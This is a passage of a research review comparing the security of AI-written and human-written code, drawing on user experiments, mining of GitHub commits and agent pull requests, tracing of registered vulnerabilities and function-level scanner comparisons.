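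Later studies have not confirmed that AI increases misplaced confidence. Asare and colleagues found that people without Copilot were less sure that their code for the harder problem was secure, but their scores were also lower, so their doubts were partly justified. In the Gemini study, participants rated the security of their solutions at 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid one. Jost and colleagues didn't test whether these small differences were statistically significant, and the actual security scores rose in the same order.

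The Copilot study is the closest thing to a replication of the study by Perry and colleagues, and used almost the same statement, "I believe that I solved this task securely". On the connection task, 64% of those who had used Copilot agreed with it, compared with 77% of those who hadn't. On the OAuth task, the figures were reversed. Across both tasks, 70% agreed whether or not they had used Copilot. Fewer people disagreed after using Copilot (3 of 44, compared with 8 of 44), but Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect.

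The evidence is better that developers are overconfident whether or not they use AI. None of the 88 solutions in the Copilot study was fully secure, yet participants recognized this in only 11 cases. Full security is a strict standard, and some participants who called their code secure may have meant only that they had taken reasonable precautions. Still, participants in the Gemini study rated the security of their programs above 5 out of 7, though the programs avoided only about two of the five flaws.

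Gemini users rated the tool only about 4 out of 7 on average for producing secure code, well below the rating they gave their own finished programs, so their confidence doesn't seem to come mainly from trust in the tool. Many said they could judge its suggestions using their own knowledge or other sources. They may therefore be relying more on their own review than on Gemini, in which case warning them that AI makes mistakes would do little to reduce their overconfidence.

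### Why the results differ

*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes the experimental findings as fragmented and notes that they vary with the design of the study. The five experiments that used ordinary, unpoisoned tools differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Participants | Language | AI model or tool | Asked for or expected secure code | Security with AI |
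|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Python, JavaScript, C | Codex | Tasks described as security-related | Worse on four of five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, mostly students | C | Smaller Codex model | Study described as being about writing code with AI | About the same rate |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | C | Copilot | Yes | No significant difference |
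| Jost and colleagues | 159 freelancers | Python | Gemini | Yes | Slightly better, not significant |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 freelancers | Java | Copilot with GPT-4o | Yes | No significant difference |

One possible explanation, that assistants do less harm in C, has limited support. Both experiments conducted entirely in C found no clear harm, and C was the exception among Perry and colleagues' tasks. But their assistant often answered the C task in JavaScript or Go, and no participant copied its output, so that exception is weak evidence of how assistance affects C code.

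The type of flaw and the age of the model probably matter more. Codex often built database queries by joining text, and its users wrote injectable queries at least as often as people working alone. In the Gemini study, AI users wrote fewer of them. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so this is only a hint that newer models help developers avoid a mistake that older models often introduced, though it agrees with the laboratory tests. Newer models have not yet helped as clearly with flaws caused by a missing check.

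Experience could affect the results in both directions. Experienced developers are better at spotting bad suggestions, but they also make fewer mistakes without AI, so good suggestions help them less. The experiments are too small to separate these effects. In the Gemini study, for instance, participants without security experience scored 2.68 with the paid version and 1.80 with no AI, but these averages come from groups of only 19 and 20 people.

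The scoring also affects the comparison, because three of the studies scored security only for programs that worked or nearly worked. If an assistant helps weaker programmers finish, their programs are scored, while the unfinished programs of similar programmers without AI are not. On the OAuth task, fewer than half of the unassisted developers produced working code, and they were probably the more skilled ones. Similar security in the two sets of finished programs could therefore hide a benefit from Copilot. The additional insecure programs are still a problem for the software's owner if someone puts them into use.

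In most of these experiments, participants were told that security mattered, which could make both groups more careful and reduce the difference between them. At work, a request for a new feature may not mention security. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often accepted insecure suggestions, such as an outdated method of protecting passwords, but used less insecure code when given security prompts and guidelines.

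### Supervising an agent

The controlled experiments all tested assistants that supply pieces of code while a person writes a fairly small program. No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have compared the security of whole features built by supervised agents with that of the same features written by people. A person supervising an agent has to decide which commands it may run, as well as review its code.

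*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. An action such as running a command or reading a private file can do harm that leaves no trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review wouldn't reveal it.

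The 61% figure is based on developers' own accounts of their habits, and it includes anyone who is lax about even one type of action, however harmless. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps knowing about the risk doesn't make people more careful, or perhaps the heaviest users of agents hear about more incidents and also have more actions to approve.

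Two other studies looked at people working with agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using their usual agents on their own tasks and had them draw diagrams of how they supervise the work. This gives a realistic picture of supervision, but it can't measure whether using an agent leads to more flaws because each developer worked on a different task. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of students, found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding, and that participants could finish tasks without comprehending the code. A developer who doesn't understand the code could still run the tests, but would have trouble noticing a missing permission check or an unrequested default key.

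## Flaws found in public code repositories

Researchers can search public code repositories for flaws in software that people wrote for their own purposes rather than for an experiment. But a project's version history doesn't show which lines a model wrote, so these studies all start by looking for traces of AI tools.

### How researchers recognize AI-written code

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for commits made with AI coding tools. Some coding agents commit from their own accounts, so the author name and email address on the commit identify them. Others commit under the developer's name and add a line to the commit message that lists the tool as a co-author. The researchers found 29 AI tools in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) and kept the five with more than 10,000 commits each: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin.

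Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the commits and confirmed the AI tool identified by the automatic search in all 99 still available. They relied on the same names and messages as the search, so their check shows that it worked as intended, but not how much of each commit a model wrote. A developer may have written half of a commit that lists an AI co-author.

A programmer's name can also be mistaken for an AI tool's. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI use in commits that fixed known vulnerabilities. They linked 498 security advisories (published notices of a vulnerability) to AI tools, but then discarded 29 because the co-author named Devin was one of two human programmers.

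Missing traces of AI use are a bigger problem. When a developer accepts a suggestion in the editor, the code enters the project under the developer's name with nothing to mark it as AI-written. Some developers remove the co-author line that credits the AI tool. Many projects merge a pull request as a single commit, which can delete the line by accident. A settings file for an agent shows that a project uses AI, but not in which commits.

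Repository studies therefore cover code from agents much better than code from autocomplete, and they mostly cover developers who are open about using agents. Unlabeled AI-written code could be worse if developers who hide their use of AI also review the code less, or better if they rewrite more of it.

### Scanning each commit before and after

Liu and colleagues analyzed 302,579 commits of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code from 6,299 repositories. They scanned each changed file before and after the commit, using Pylint and ESLint to check for errors and poor style, and Semgrep to check for security problems.

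One of their examples comes from Firecrawl, a tool for collecting text from websites. Devin edited a function so that it passed on a setting called `cache`, but the function never defined `cache`. The method assigns the mistake to Devin in four steps:

1. Scan the file as it was before the commit and list the alerts.
2. Scan the file again after the commit.
3. Pair up alerts that have the same rule and message on the same or a nearby line. This step is necessary because new lines push old alerts further down the file.
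4. Count an unpaired alert in the second list as introduced if the commit changed that line. Count an unpaired alert in the first list as fixed.

The alert about `cache` appears only in the second list and is on a line that Devin changed, so it counts as introduced. The function would crash whenever someone used it, and a maintainer removed the mistake 42 days later. The method misses some errors of this kind because, when a commit deletes a variable's definition, the alert appears wherever the program still uses it, often on lines the commit didn't change.

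| Kind of issue | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Commits that introduced any | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 1.7% |
| Any | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 | 9.1% |

The share of commits that introduced an issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. These shares are a poor way to rank the tools, because developers may use them for different work and larger commits have more code that could contain mistakes.

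Some of the maintainability issues are more serious than the name suggests. The study's most common alert, with 41,374 cases, was for code that catches every kind of error. In ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a step that reads a data file and continues if anything goes wrong. This could produce the same kind of silent error as the shop's empty list.

The correctness issues, by contrast, are mostly mistakes that cause a visible crash once the program reaches them, and 82% are undefined names. The affected commits average about 18 correctness issues each, probably because one missing definition triggers an alert every time the name appears. The number of affected commits is therefore a better guide than the number of issues.

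The security figure includes both exploitable flaws and risky habits. About 38% of the alerts concern the standard JavaScript commands for building a file path, which are dangerous only if an outsider can choose part of the path. Other alerts point to clearer flaws, such as one in Microsoft's Data Formulator, where Copilot pasted a user-supplied table name straight into a database query, the same mistake as in the shop's account lookup. That flaw stayed in the code for several weeks.

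Two of the researchers also read 99 of the reported issues and judged 86% to be real. A random sample of that size would include only about five security issues, so the false positive rate for security alerts could be very different from the overall rate.

The study has no control group of human-written commits. Liu and colleagues decided against one because developers often use AI without labeling it, so they couldn't be sure that unlabeled commits were human work. The 9.1% therefore can't show whether AI-written commits are worse than others.

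Liu and colleagues compared the issues that AI commits introduced with the issues those commits fixed. The commits removed slightly more maintainability issues than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. This comparison can't replace a control group, because a growing project gains more code than it loses, and new code brings new alerts whoever writes it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on human-written projects, which also found that such problems build up mainly when people add code.

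### How long the issues last

To find out which issues survived, Liu and colleagues scanned the latest version of each project for the same alerts with similar code around them. They found 105,364 of the 464,900 issues they tracked (22.7%).

| Age of the issue | Still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

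The share of issues that remain is about the same for the newest and oldest groups. If developers kept finding and repairing these issues, the share should be lower for the oldest group. Perhaps most issues that disappear do so within a few weeks, and the others tend to stay.

An issue can also disappear without anyone noticing it, so the other 77.3% is not the share that developers caught. If a developer deletes or rewrites a whole file, all its issues count as gone. The researchers searched every branch of each project, including any that developers had abandoned, and an issue on an abandoned branch would also count as gone.

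The true survival rate may be higher than 22.7%. The accuracy figures from the researchers' manual check imply that 48 of the 99 sampled issues had survived, about twice the overall rate. But they drew this sample from a small set of commits they had already verified, and those commits may be unusual. A few very large commits whose code later disappeared may also lower the overall rate.

How long individual flaws last varies widely. The ArchiveBox developers fixed their error handling within hours, in a commit responding to comments from an AI reviewer. In a set of tools for the agent framework CrewAI, Devin added a web request with no time limit in December 2024, so the program can wait forever if the other server doesn't answer. The request was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

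### Security in agents' pull requests

Many other repository studies use AIDev, a collection of about 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents. The research on pull request descriptions that don't match the code also used it.

In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) examined AI agents' "silent" pull requests, which developers merged or closed without commenting. These made up 69.8% of the agents' pull requests to popular Python projects. The researchers ran Semgrep on the whole project before and after each of 4,762 silent pull requests, and 98.53% left the number of security alerts unchanged.

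This is a net figure, so a pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another counts as no change. Many of the changes were probably small, since about 60% also left the code's measured complexity unchanged. OpenAI's Codex produced 4,557 of the pull requests, so the result is weak evidence about the other four agents.

Hasan and colleagues also counted new and removed alerts separately, but those counts look unreliable. Among Cursor's merged pull requests, for example, 9.8% introduced an alert about missing resource limits and 9.8% removed one. Such matches occur for nearly every agent, though the researchers call them coincidental. The comparison may have counted an old alert as both removed and new when the line it flagged moved. Liu and colleagues' pairing step is meant to prevent this error.

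In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used keywords and a language model to pick out 675 security-related pull requests from 33,596 in AIDev. Semgrep found at least one new alert in 104 of them (15.4%), with 853 alerts in total.

Inefficient text-matching patterns, which can make a program hang on certain inputs, caused the most alerts (36.2%). Command injection followed with 13.0%, and path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, with 10.3%. But 289 of the 306 alerts about text matching came from at most 15 Copilot pull requests, all of which the projects rejected. The same pull requests produced most of the command injection alerts. Path traversal is a better example of a recurring weakness, because it was the most common type in the merged work of three agents (Copilot, Devin and Codex).

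Reviewers didn't seem to reject changes because of these flaws. In the combined results for each agent, 51 of the 354 merged pull requests had alerts (14.4%), compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13.2%). Some of the alerts were probably false positives that reviewers were right to ignore. Acceptance depended more on the project's usual merge rate and the submitter's record. Many rejections had causes such as inactivity or missing tests.

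Reviewers seem to treat security-related changes more cautiously in general. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition and found 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same data. Projects took longer to review these than the agents' other pull requests and merged a smaller share. Most added protective measures such as tests, configuration or better error handling, and relatively few repaired a specific vulnerability. Long and complicated pull requests were more likely to fail, and length and complexity mattered more than whether the text mentioned security. Reviewers who are wary of complexity may still miss a path traversal flaw in a short, tidy change.

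*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) is one of the few studies that directly measure what checks miss. It found that human and automated review failed to catch 81.1% of the genuine secrets, meaning leaked passwords and keys, in agent-assisted pull requests before developers merged them. The catch rate *c* in the earlier formula was therefore about 19% for this flaw, although this counts only the secrets that the researchers found. People had introduced 67.6% of the secrets, so pull requests under an agent's name also contain many human mistakes.

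### Why the laboratory percentages are higher

The shares from repositories vary from under 2% to almost 40%, largely because researchers count different things:

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Silent pull requests that changed the net number of security alerts | 1.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | AI-labeled commits that introduced a security alert | 1.7% |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Security-related pull requests that introduced a security alert | 15.4% |
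| Sakib and colleagues | Pull requests with at least one "security smell" | 38.9% |

Sakib and colleagues used a language model to find security smells, which are signs of possible weaknesses and a much broader category than exploitable flaws. Most of the smells (82.3%) concerned how a project obtains outside software. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public repositories. Of these files, 12.1% contained a detectable weakness, though a whole file has more room for weaknesses than a single commit.

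Laboratory figures are often far higher. Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of Copilot's programs, and Zhao and colleagues report that 79.3% of one agent's working solutions were insecure. These results can be consistent with a rate of 1.7% in repositories. Let *r* be the share of changes in which a vulnerability could arise at all, *f* the share of those that the AI gets wrong, and *v* the share of the resulting flaws that a scanner can recognize. Ignoring false positives, the share of changes with a new security alert is then

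*r* × *f* × *v*.

A laboratory test uses only risky tasks, so *r* is 100% and the result mainly measures *f*. The SusVibes tests also check directly for a known flaw, which makes *v* high. In a repository, *r* is much lower. If *r* is 5%, *f* is 40% and *v* is 80%, only 1.6% of changes will produce an alert. Rabbi and colleagues selected changes with a higher *r*, which probably explains much of their higher figure.

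But an *r* of 20% and a *v* of 20% also give 1.6%. In the first case, 2% of all changes contain a vulnerability, and in the second, 8% do. The low repository figures therefore don't show that the code is safe, especially as scanners are bad at detecting missing permission checks.

### From a registered vulnerability back to its origin

A registered vulnerability is stronger evidence of a real flaw than a scanner alert. In May 2025, Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab began tracing registered vulnerabilities to AI tools in a project called Vibe Security Radar. The lab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains the method.

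Suppose the shop had published its account lookup as open-source software, and someone had reported the injection flaw. The Radar would first find the commit that fixed it. It would then use git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the faulty query, and check that commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools. If it found one, a language model would read both commits and judge whether the earlier one had caused the vulnerability.

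Checking only the repair for AI names would give the wrong answer about whether AI wrote the flaw, because agents now write many repairs. Segal and colleagues found declared AI use or newly added agent files in the commits cited by 6.4% to 9.9% of the advisories published each month from July to September 2026.

The method works best when the flaw is in a particular line. If the repair only adds a missing login check, there is no faulty line to trace, and the neighboring lines may have a different author. The Radar could therefore miss some of the access-control flaws that agents tend to introduce.

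By March 20, 2026, the Radar had confirmed 74 AI-linked cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* classifies 14 of the cases as critical and 25 as high-risk. About 18 date from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March.

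The project's own page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 cases among 46,831 advisories in its latest count, which runs up to March 24, 2026. *Vibe Coding*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama written after mid-July, still found 78 cases there, so the project doesn't seem to have updated the public figure for months.

These 78 cases are 0.17% of the advisories, but the Radar can only trace advisories with a known fix, which 24% had. Among advisories with a known fix, the share is about 0.7%. Even that is a minimum, since the Radar detects only labeled AI use. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that the remaining vulnerabilities were not necessarily written by humans, because the team just couldn't detect AI involvement in them.

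Zhao estimates that the real number is 5 to 10 times higher, or 400 to 700 cases according to Infosecurity Magazine. The estimate relies partly on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. Its developers appear to have written much of it with AI, but most traces of AI use are gone, so the Radar could confirm only about 20 cases. A multiple of 5 to 10 is plausible, but one project is weak evidence for it because other projects may keep these traces more consistently.

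### More cases without a higher rate

The rise from 6 cases in January to 35 in March could have happened without AI tools writing worse code, because the count also depends on how much labeled AI code exists and how hard people look for flaws in it. If the amount of code doubles and people find three times the share of its flaws, the count rises sixfold with no change in the number of flaws per line.

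Liu and colleagues' data contain 147,979 labeled AI commits from the newest three months, up from 56,955 in the period six to nine months earlier. The number of issues introduced rose 2.7-fold, but the number per commit rose only from 1.56 to 1.64.

People were also registering far more vulnerabilities overall. GitHub reviewed and published at most 422 advisories a month in 2025, but Segal and colleagues counted between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. One popular project can also affect the count. OpenClaw accounts for more than a quarter of the Radar's first 74 cases and five of the ten newest entries on its page.

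The low share of AI-linked cases is not evidence that AI-written code is safe. Many vulnerabilities are found years after the code was written, so advisories from early 2026 include many flaws from before coding agents were common. Code that agents wrote that winter had been in use for only a few months.

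## Comparisons of AI-written and human-written code

Studies comparing AI-written and human-written code differ on which has more flaws. Some compare a model's first draft with code that people have tested or revised for years. Others use AI-written code that people have edited and accepted. The studies also count flaws in different units, and the choice of unit can reverse the result.

### Per function, per line or in total

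Suppose that a 20-line function written by a person has 0.20 scanner findings on average, and a 10-line AI version has 0.15. The AI code has fewer findings per function but more per 1,000 lines (15 against 10). If developers also produce three times as many functions with AI, the total rises from 0.20 to 0.45 findings for each function they produced before.

Counting flaws per function is fairest if the AI and human versions do the same job, because it doesn't penalize a solution for being short. If the AI version is short because it leaves out much of the job, the number of flaws per line is more informative. The total number of flaws matters most to whoever runs the software.

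### The same function written by people and by models

The largest comparison is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo. They collected 787,562 human-written functions from public repositories, each with a short description by its programmer. They gave three models each function's description and first line, which contains its name and inputs, and asked each model to write the rest. They then ran the security scanner Semgrep on every version.

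The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). The last two columns of this table are approximate, calculated from the study's totals and average function lengths.

| Language | Author | Functions with a security finding | Findings per function | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 5.6% | 0.09 | 7 |
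| Python | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0% | 0.14 | 21 |
| Python | DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 0.14 | 25 |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 0.12 | 17 |
| Java | Human | 3.0% | 0.05 | 4 |
| Java | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2% | 0.13 | 15 |
| Java | DeepSeek-Coder | 19.6% | 0.35 | 45 |
| Java | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.1% | 0.10 | 14 |
| C | Human | 8.9% | 0.21 | 8 |
| C | gpt-oss-20B | 9.4% | 0.17 | 12 |
| C | DeepSeek-Coder | 9.1% | 0.18 | 25 |
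| C | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.7% | 0.13 | 11 |

In Python and Java, the AI code had more findings in either unit, and also more severe ones. Human-written Java code had 889 findings in Semgrep's top severity levels. Qwen2.5-Coder's code had 1.6 times as many, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 7.3 times and DeepSeek-Coder's 10.9 times.

The totals understate the difference in Python. About half of the findings in human-written Python code are of a single type, a missing check for unusual conditions, which Semgrep mostly rates as merely informational. If that type is excluded, GPT-3.5 Turbo's code has about three times as many findings as the human-written code, instead of 1.6 times as many. In Java, by contrast, 62% of the findings in DeepSeek-Coder's code concern debugging code left in the function or sensitive information written to a log. Developers might well remove some of this code before release.

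In C, human-written functions had the most findings per function but the fewest per 1,000 lines. They also had more severe findings in total than any of the models' functions, with 13,565 compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss-20B, 6,580 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 11,491 for DeepSeek-Coder. Most of the difference comes from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

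The models' apparent advantage in memory safety is mostly due to shorter functions. The human C functions averaged 26 lines and the AI versions 11. Per 1,000 lines, human code had about 1.8 severe findings, gpt-oss-20B 1.5, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.9 and DeepSeek-Coder 5.8.

Improta and colleagues had no tests for those shorter functions, so they couldn't check how many did everything they were supposed to do. They think the models often left out error handling and code for unusual cases. In C, 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's functions were empty or unreadable, and a scanner reports no flaws in an empty function.

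The main confounder, however, favors the human-written code. The study's generated functions had never run in a project, while people had used and revised many of the human-written ones for years. A developer who tested the generated functions would have corrected some of their flaws.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) had already compared human and AI code in Python and Java, and reported that the AI code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. The newer paper extends that dataset, so the two papers' agreement on Python and Java comes from sharing most of their data.

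### A newer model on tasks that older models failed

The three models are old by late-2026 standards, but Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 hard tasks from their collection.

| Language | Any security finding, human | Any security finding, Claude | Severe finding, human | Severe finding, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
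| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Claude's code had clearly more security findings than the human code in Python. The difference in C was on the edge of statistical significance, and the one in Java could easily be due to chance. Ordinary defects were about equally common, with 933 in Claude's code and 947 in the human code. Claude's functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Apparently only the older models write half as much code as a person.

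The choice of tasks probably makes Claude look worse than it would on ordinary work. A task qualified as hard if at least two of the older models each had three or more findings on it, with at least one type of flaw in common, whether or not the human version had any findings. This selects for mistakes that models tend to make and leaves out tasks where only the human programmer made mistakes.

### Programs that the researchers could run

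Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, avoided one weakness of the function comparison by using complete programs. They compared 1,695 accepted human solutions in C++ to 851 programming contest tasks with 7,223 programs by three open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder. They applied three kinds of security and reliability check.

The first method was static analysis. One tool flagged 45% of the human programs and 34% to 46% of the AI programs, depending on the model. Another flagged 59% of the human programs but only 28% to 34% of the AI programs. By these results, the AI code looks at least as safe as the human code.

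In the second check, the researchers ran each program with sanitizers, tools that report when a running program misuses memory or does a calculation with no defined result. The sanitizers found errors in 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. After adjusting for program length and the share of tests passed, the researchers estimate that the odds of such an error were 2.15 times as high for AI code (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

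The third was a bounded model checker, which uses logic to search for an input that would break the program, within a limited number of loop repetitions. Of the programs on which it reached a verdict, it found a violation in 60% of the human-written ones and 57% of the AI-written ones. The adjusted odds of a violation were lower for AI code (odds ratio 0.75).

I would give the sanitizer result more weight, were it not for the way the human programs were chosen.

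The contest judges had already accepted the human programs, so the programmers could test and correct their work first, while each AI program was a single attempt. Adjusting for the tests passed removes only part of this advantage. The model checker may also consider inputs that the contest rules exclude, in which case some of the violations it reported could never occur. It reached a verdict on 59% of the human programs but only 33% to 39% of each AI model's programs.

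### Places where a person had already made a mistake

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) tested Copilot at 153 places in C and C++ projects where a developer had once introduced a vulnerability. The researchers deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue from there. Copilot repeated the vulnerability in 33.3% of cases, wrote the developers' later fix in 25.5%, and wrote something else in the other 41.2%.

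Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities. Their design can't support that, because they tested Copilot only on code where developers had already introduced a vulnerability, which made the human failure rate 100%. A second group of developers, given the same unfinished files, would also have avoided many of the original mistakes, but the study didn't measure how many. The researchers also didn't look for new vulnerabilities, so there may be some in the 41.2% of Copilot's outputs that matched neither the original vulnerable code nor its fix.

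Copilot's results varied by type of flaw. With improper input validation, it repeated the flaw in every case where the researchers could match its code to either the flaw or the fix. It did better with null pointers, where a program tries to use data that isn't there. Copilot also wrote the fix more often for recent vulnerabilities, in 41% of the cases from 2019 compared with 16% of those from 2017. The researchers couldn't establish whether its training data included some of the fixes.

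### Code that people had accepted into their projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-written and human-written code from real projects. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment described. They then matched each piece of AI-written code with human code from the same project, in the same language and usually of similar length. The human code dated from before the project's first known use of AI.

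GitHub's scanner CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. High-risk alerts were about equally common, at 0.514 and 0.52 per 1,000 lines. Much of the overall difference comes from two types of alert for harmless, unused code. These alerts made up 44.6% of the AI total and 51.0% of the human total. Without them, the AI code would have about 16% fewer alerts per line than the human code, instead of 26% fewer.

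These results conflict with the function comparison. Mao and colleagues found more high-risk alerts in human code for Python and Java, the same languages in which Improta and colleagues reported more severe findings in AI code. For C, Mao and colleagues found more in AI code. Likely reasons for the conflict are the studies' different scanners and human editing. Mao and colleagues examined code that a developer had chosen to keep, often after changing it, so their figures reflect the developer's checks as well as the model's mistakes.

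That editing and the reliance on code that developers had labeled as AI-written are also the study's main confounders. Copying could affect the comparison too, because a scanner counts a copied flaw every time it appears, and about 27% of the human code duplicated code in other files, compared with 13% of the AI code.

### Repairs after a change is merged

Some studies compare finished work by counting later repairs. Mao and colleagues found that files with AI code needed more follow-up changes within 90 days, though a small number of cases accounted for much of the difference. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared merged pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories. A verified fix followed 4.5% of the agents' pull requests within 30 days, and the odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests. If that ratio is unadjusted, the human rate was about 3%.

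A higher repair rate doesn't necessarily mean more flaws. Agents wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to their own pull requests, and developers who can hand a repair to an agent may fix small problems that others would leave alone. Agents and people may also get different kinds of work.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the commits that introduced them. The share of pull requests containing such a commit differed significantly between agents and people in only one quarter. The share for agents fell over time, which may mean they improved, but people have also had less time to find bugs in the newest code.

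All comparisons of merged code depend partly on how the code was reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among reviewed pull requests in the same repositories, people alone reviewed 8% of those by agents and 25% of those by humans. The gap narrows when mixed reviews by people and AI tools are included, with people taking part in 42% of reviews of agents' work and 47% of reviews of human work. These figures cover only reviews that left a record.

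### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured whole projects instead of individual pieces of code. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Most of the 806 adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose warnings rise by 50% in projects that adopt Cursor and by 15% in the rest over the same period. Dividing 1.50 by 1.15 gives an estimated effect of about 30%. The division removes any trend that affects both groups equally. He et al. used a version that also allows for different adoption dates.

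Adopting Cursor increased static analysis warnings by an estimated 30% and code complexity by an estimated 42%. The warnings cover reliability and maintainability as well as security. Developers also added more code, but the increase was concentrated in the first two months, while the additional warnings persisted.

When the researchers controlled for the size of the code base, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. The projects had more warnings mainly because they had more code. However, if Cursor leads people to write longer code for the same features, controlling for size hides part of the harm.

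The main confounder is a team's reason for adopting Cursor. A team may adopt it because they plan to expand their project, which would have added code and warnings even without Cursor. Matching projects on earlier activity reduces this problem but can't account for a team's plans. Many of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not the effect of using AI versus using none.

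### More flaws or different flaws

AI-written code could be more hazardous even if it had the same number of flaws as human code. Programmers developed today's scanners, review habits and quality scores around human mistakes. If models make different mistakes, those checks may catch fewer of them. In the earlier formula, *n* would be the same for both, but *c* would be lower for AI-written code.

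Suppose that people and models each introduce 10 flaws per thousand changes, and that the usual checks catch 90% of familiar flaws and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 8 of the human flaws are familiar and 2 are not, the checks miss 2.4. If the model's proportions are the reverse, the checks miss 6.6, nearly three times as many.

There is good evidence that AI-written and human-written code contain different mixes of flaws. In Python, GPT-3.5 Turbo's code had 13,419 findings for operating-system command injection, compared with 2,243 in the human code. In the C++ programs, heap buffer overflows were about ten times as frequent in AI code, while reads outside the bounds of an array were more frequent in human code. Mao and colleagues found relatively more problems with error handling in AI code, including errors that a program detects and then ignores.

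But these are mostly differences in proportion, and security specialists already know all of these flaws. The same three types of memory-safety flaw are the most common in every author's C code in the function comparison, and the same two types of unused code are the most common for both groups in Mao and colleagues' data.

It is harder to test whether existing checks catch a smaller share of flaws in AI-written code than in human-written code. A scanner study can't test this alone, because it counts only the flaws that the scanner caught. The C++ study comes closer, because running the programs revealed an excess of flaws in the AI-written ones that static analysis did not show. But the model checker showed a difference in the opposite direction, and the checks that found the excess are standard tools that programmers developed for human code.

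Improta and colleagues compared the code using the maintainability index, a common but relatively crude score based on a function's length, branching and vocabulary. The AI code scored better than the human code in all three languages, even in Python and Java, where it had more security findings. The index rewards short functions, so a team that used it to decide what to review would tend to skip the AI code.

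The other signal is how predictable the code is. In human code, less predictable functions had slightly more defects, after adjustment for length (a correlation of 0.06 in Python). The relationship was reversed for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder (−0.18 and −0.14), because their most predictable functions were often boilerplate that repeated the same defect. A tool that sends the least predictable code to a reviewer first would therefore prioritize the wrong functions for these two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's code showed the same pattern as human code. All the correlations are weak, though, so the tool wouldn't be much use for human code either.

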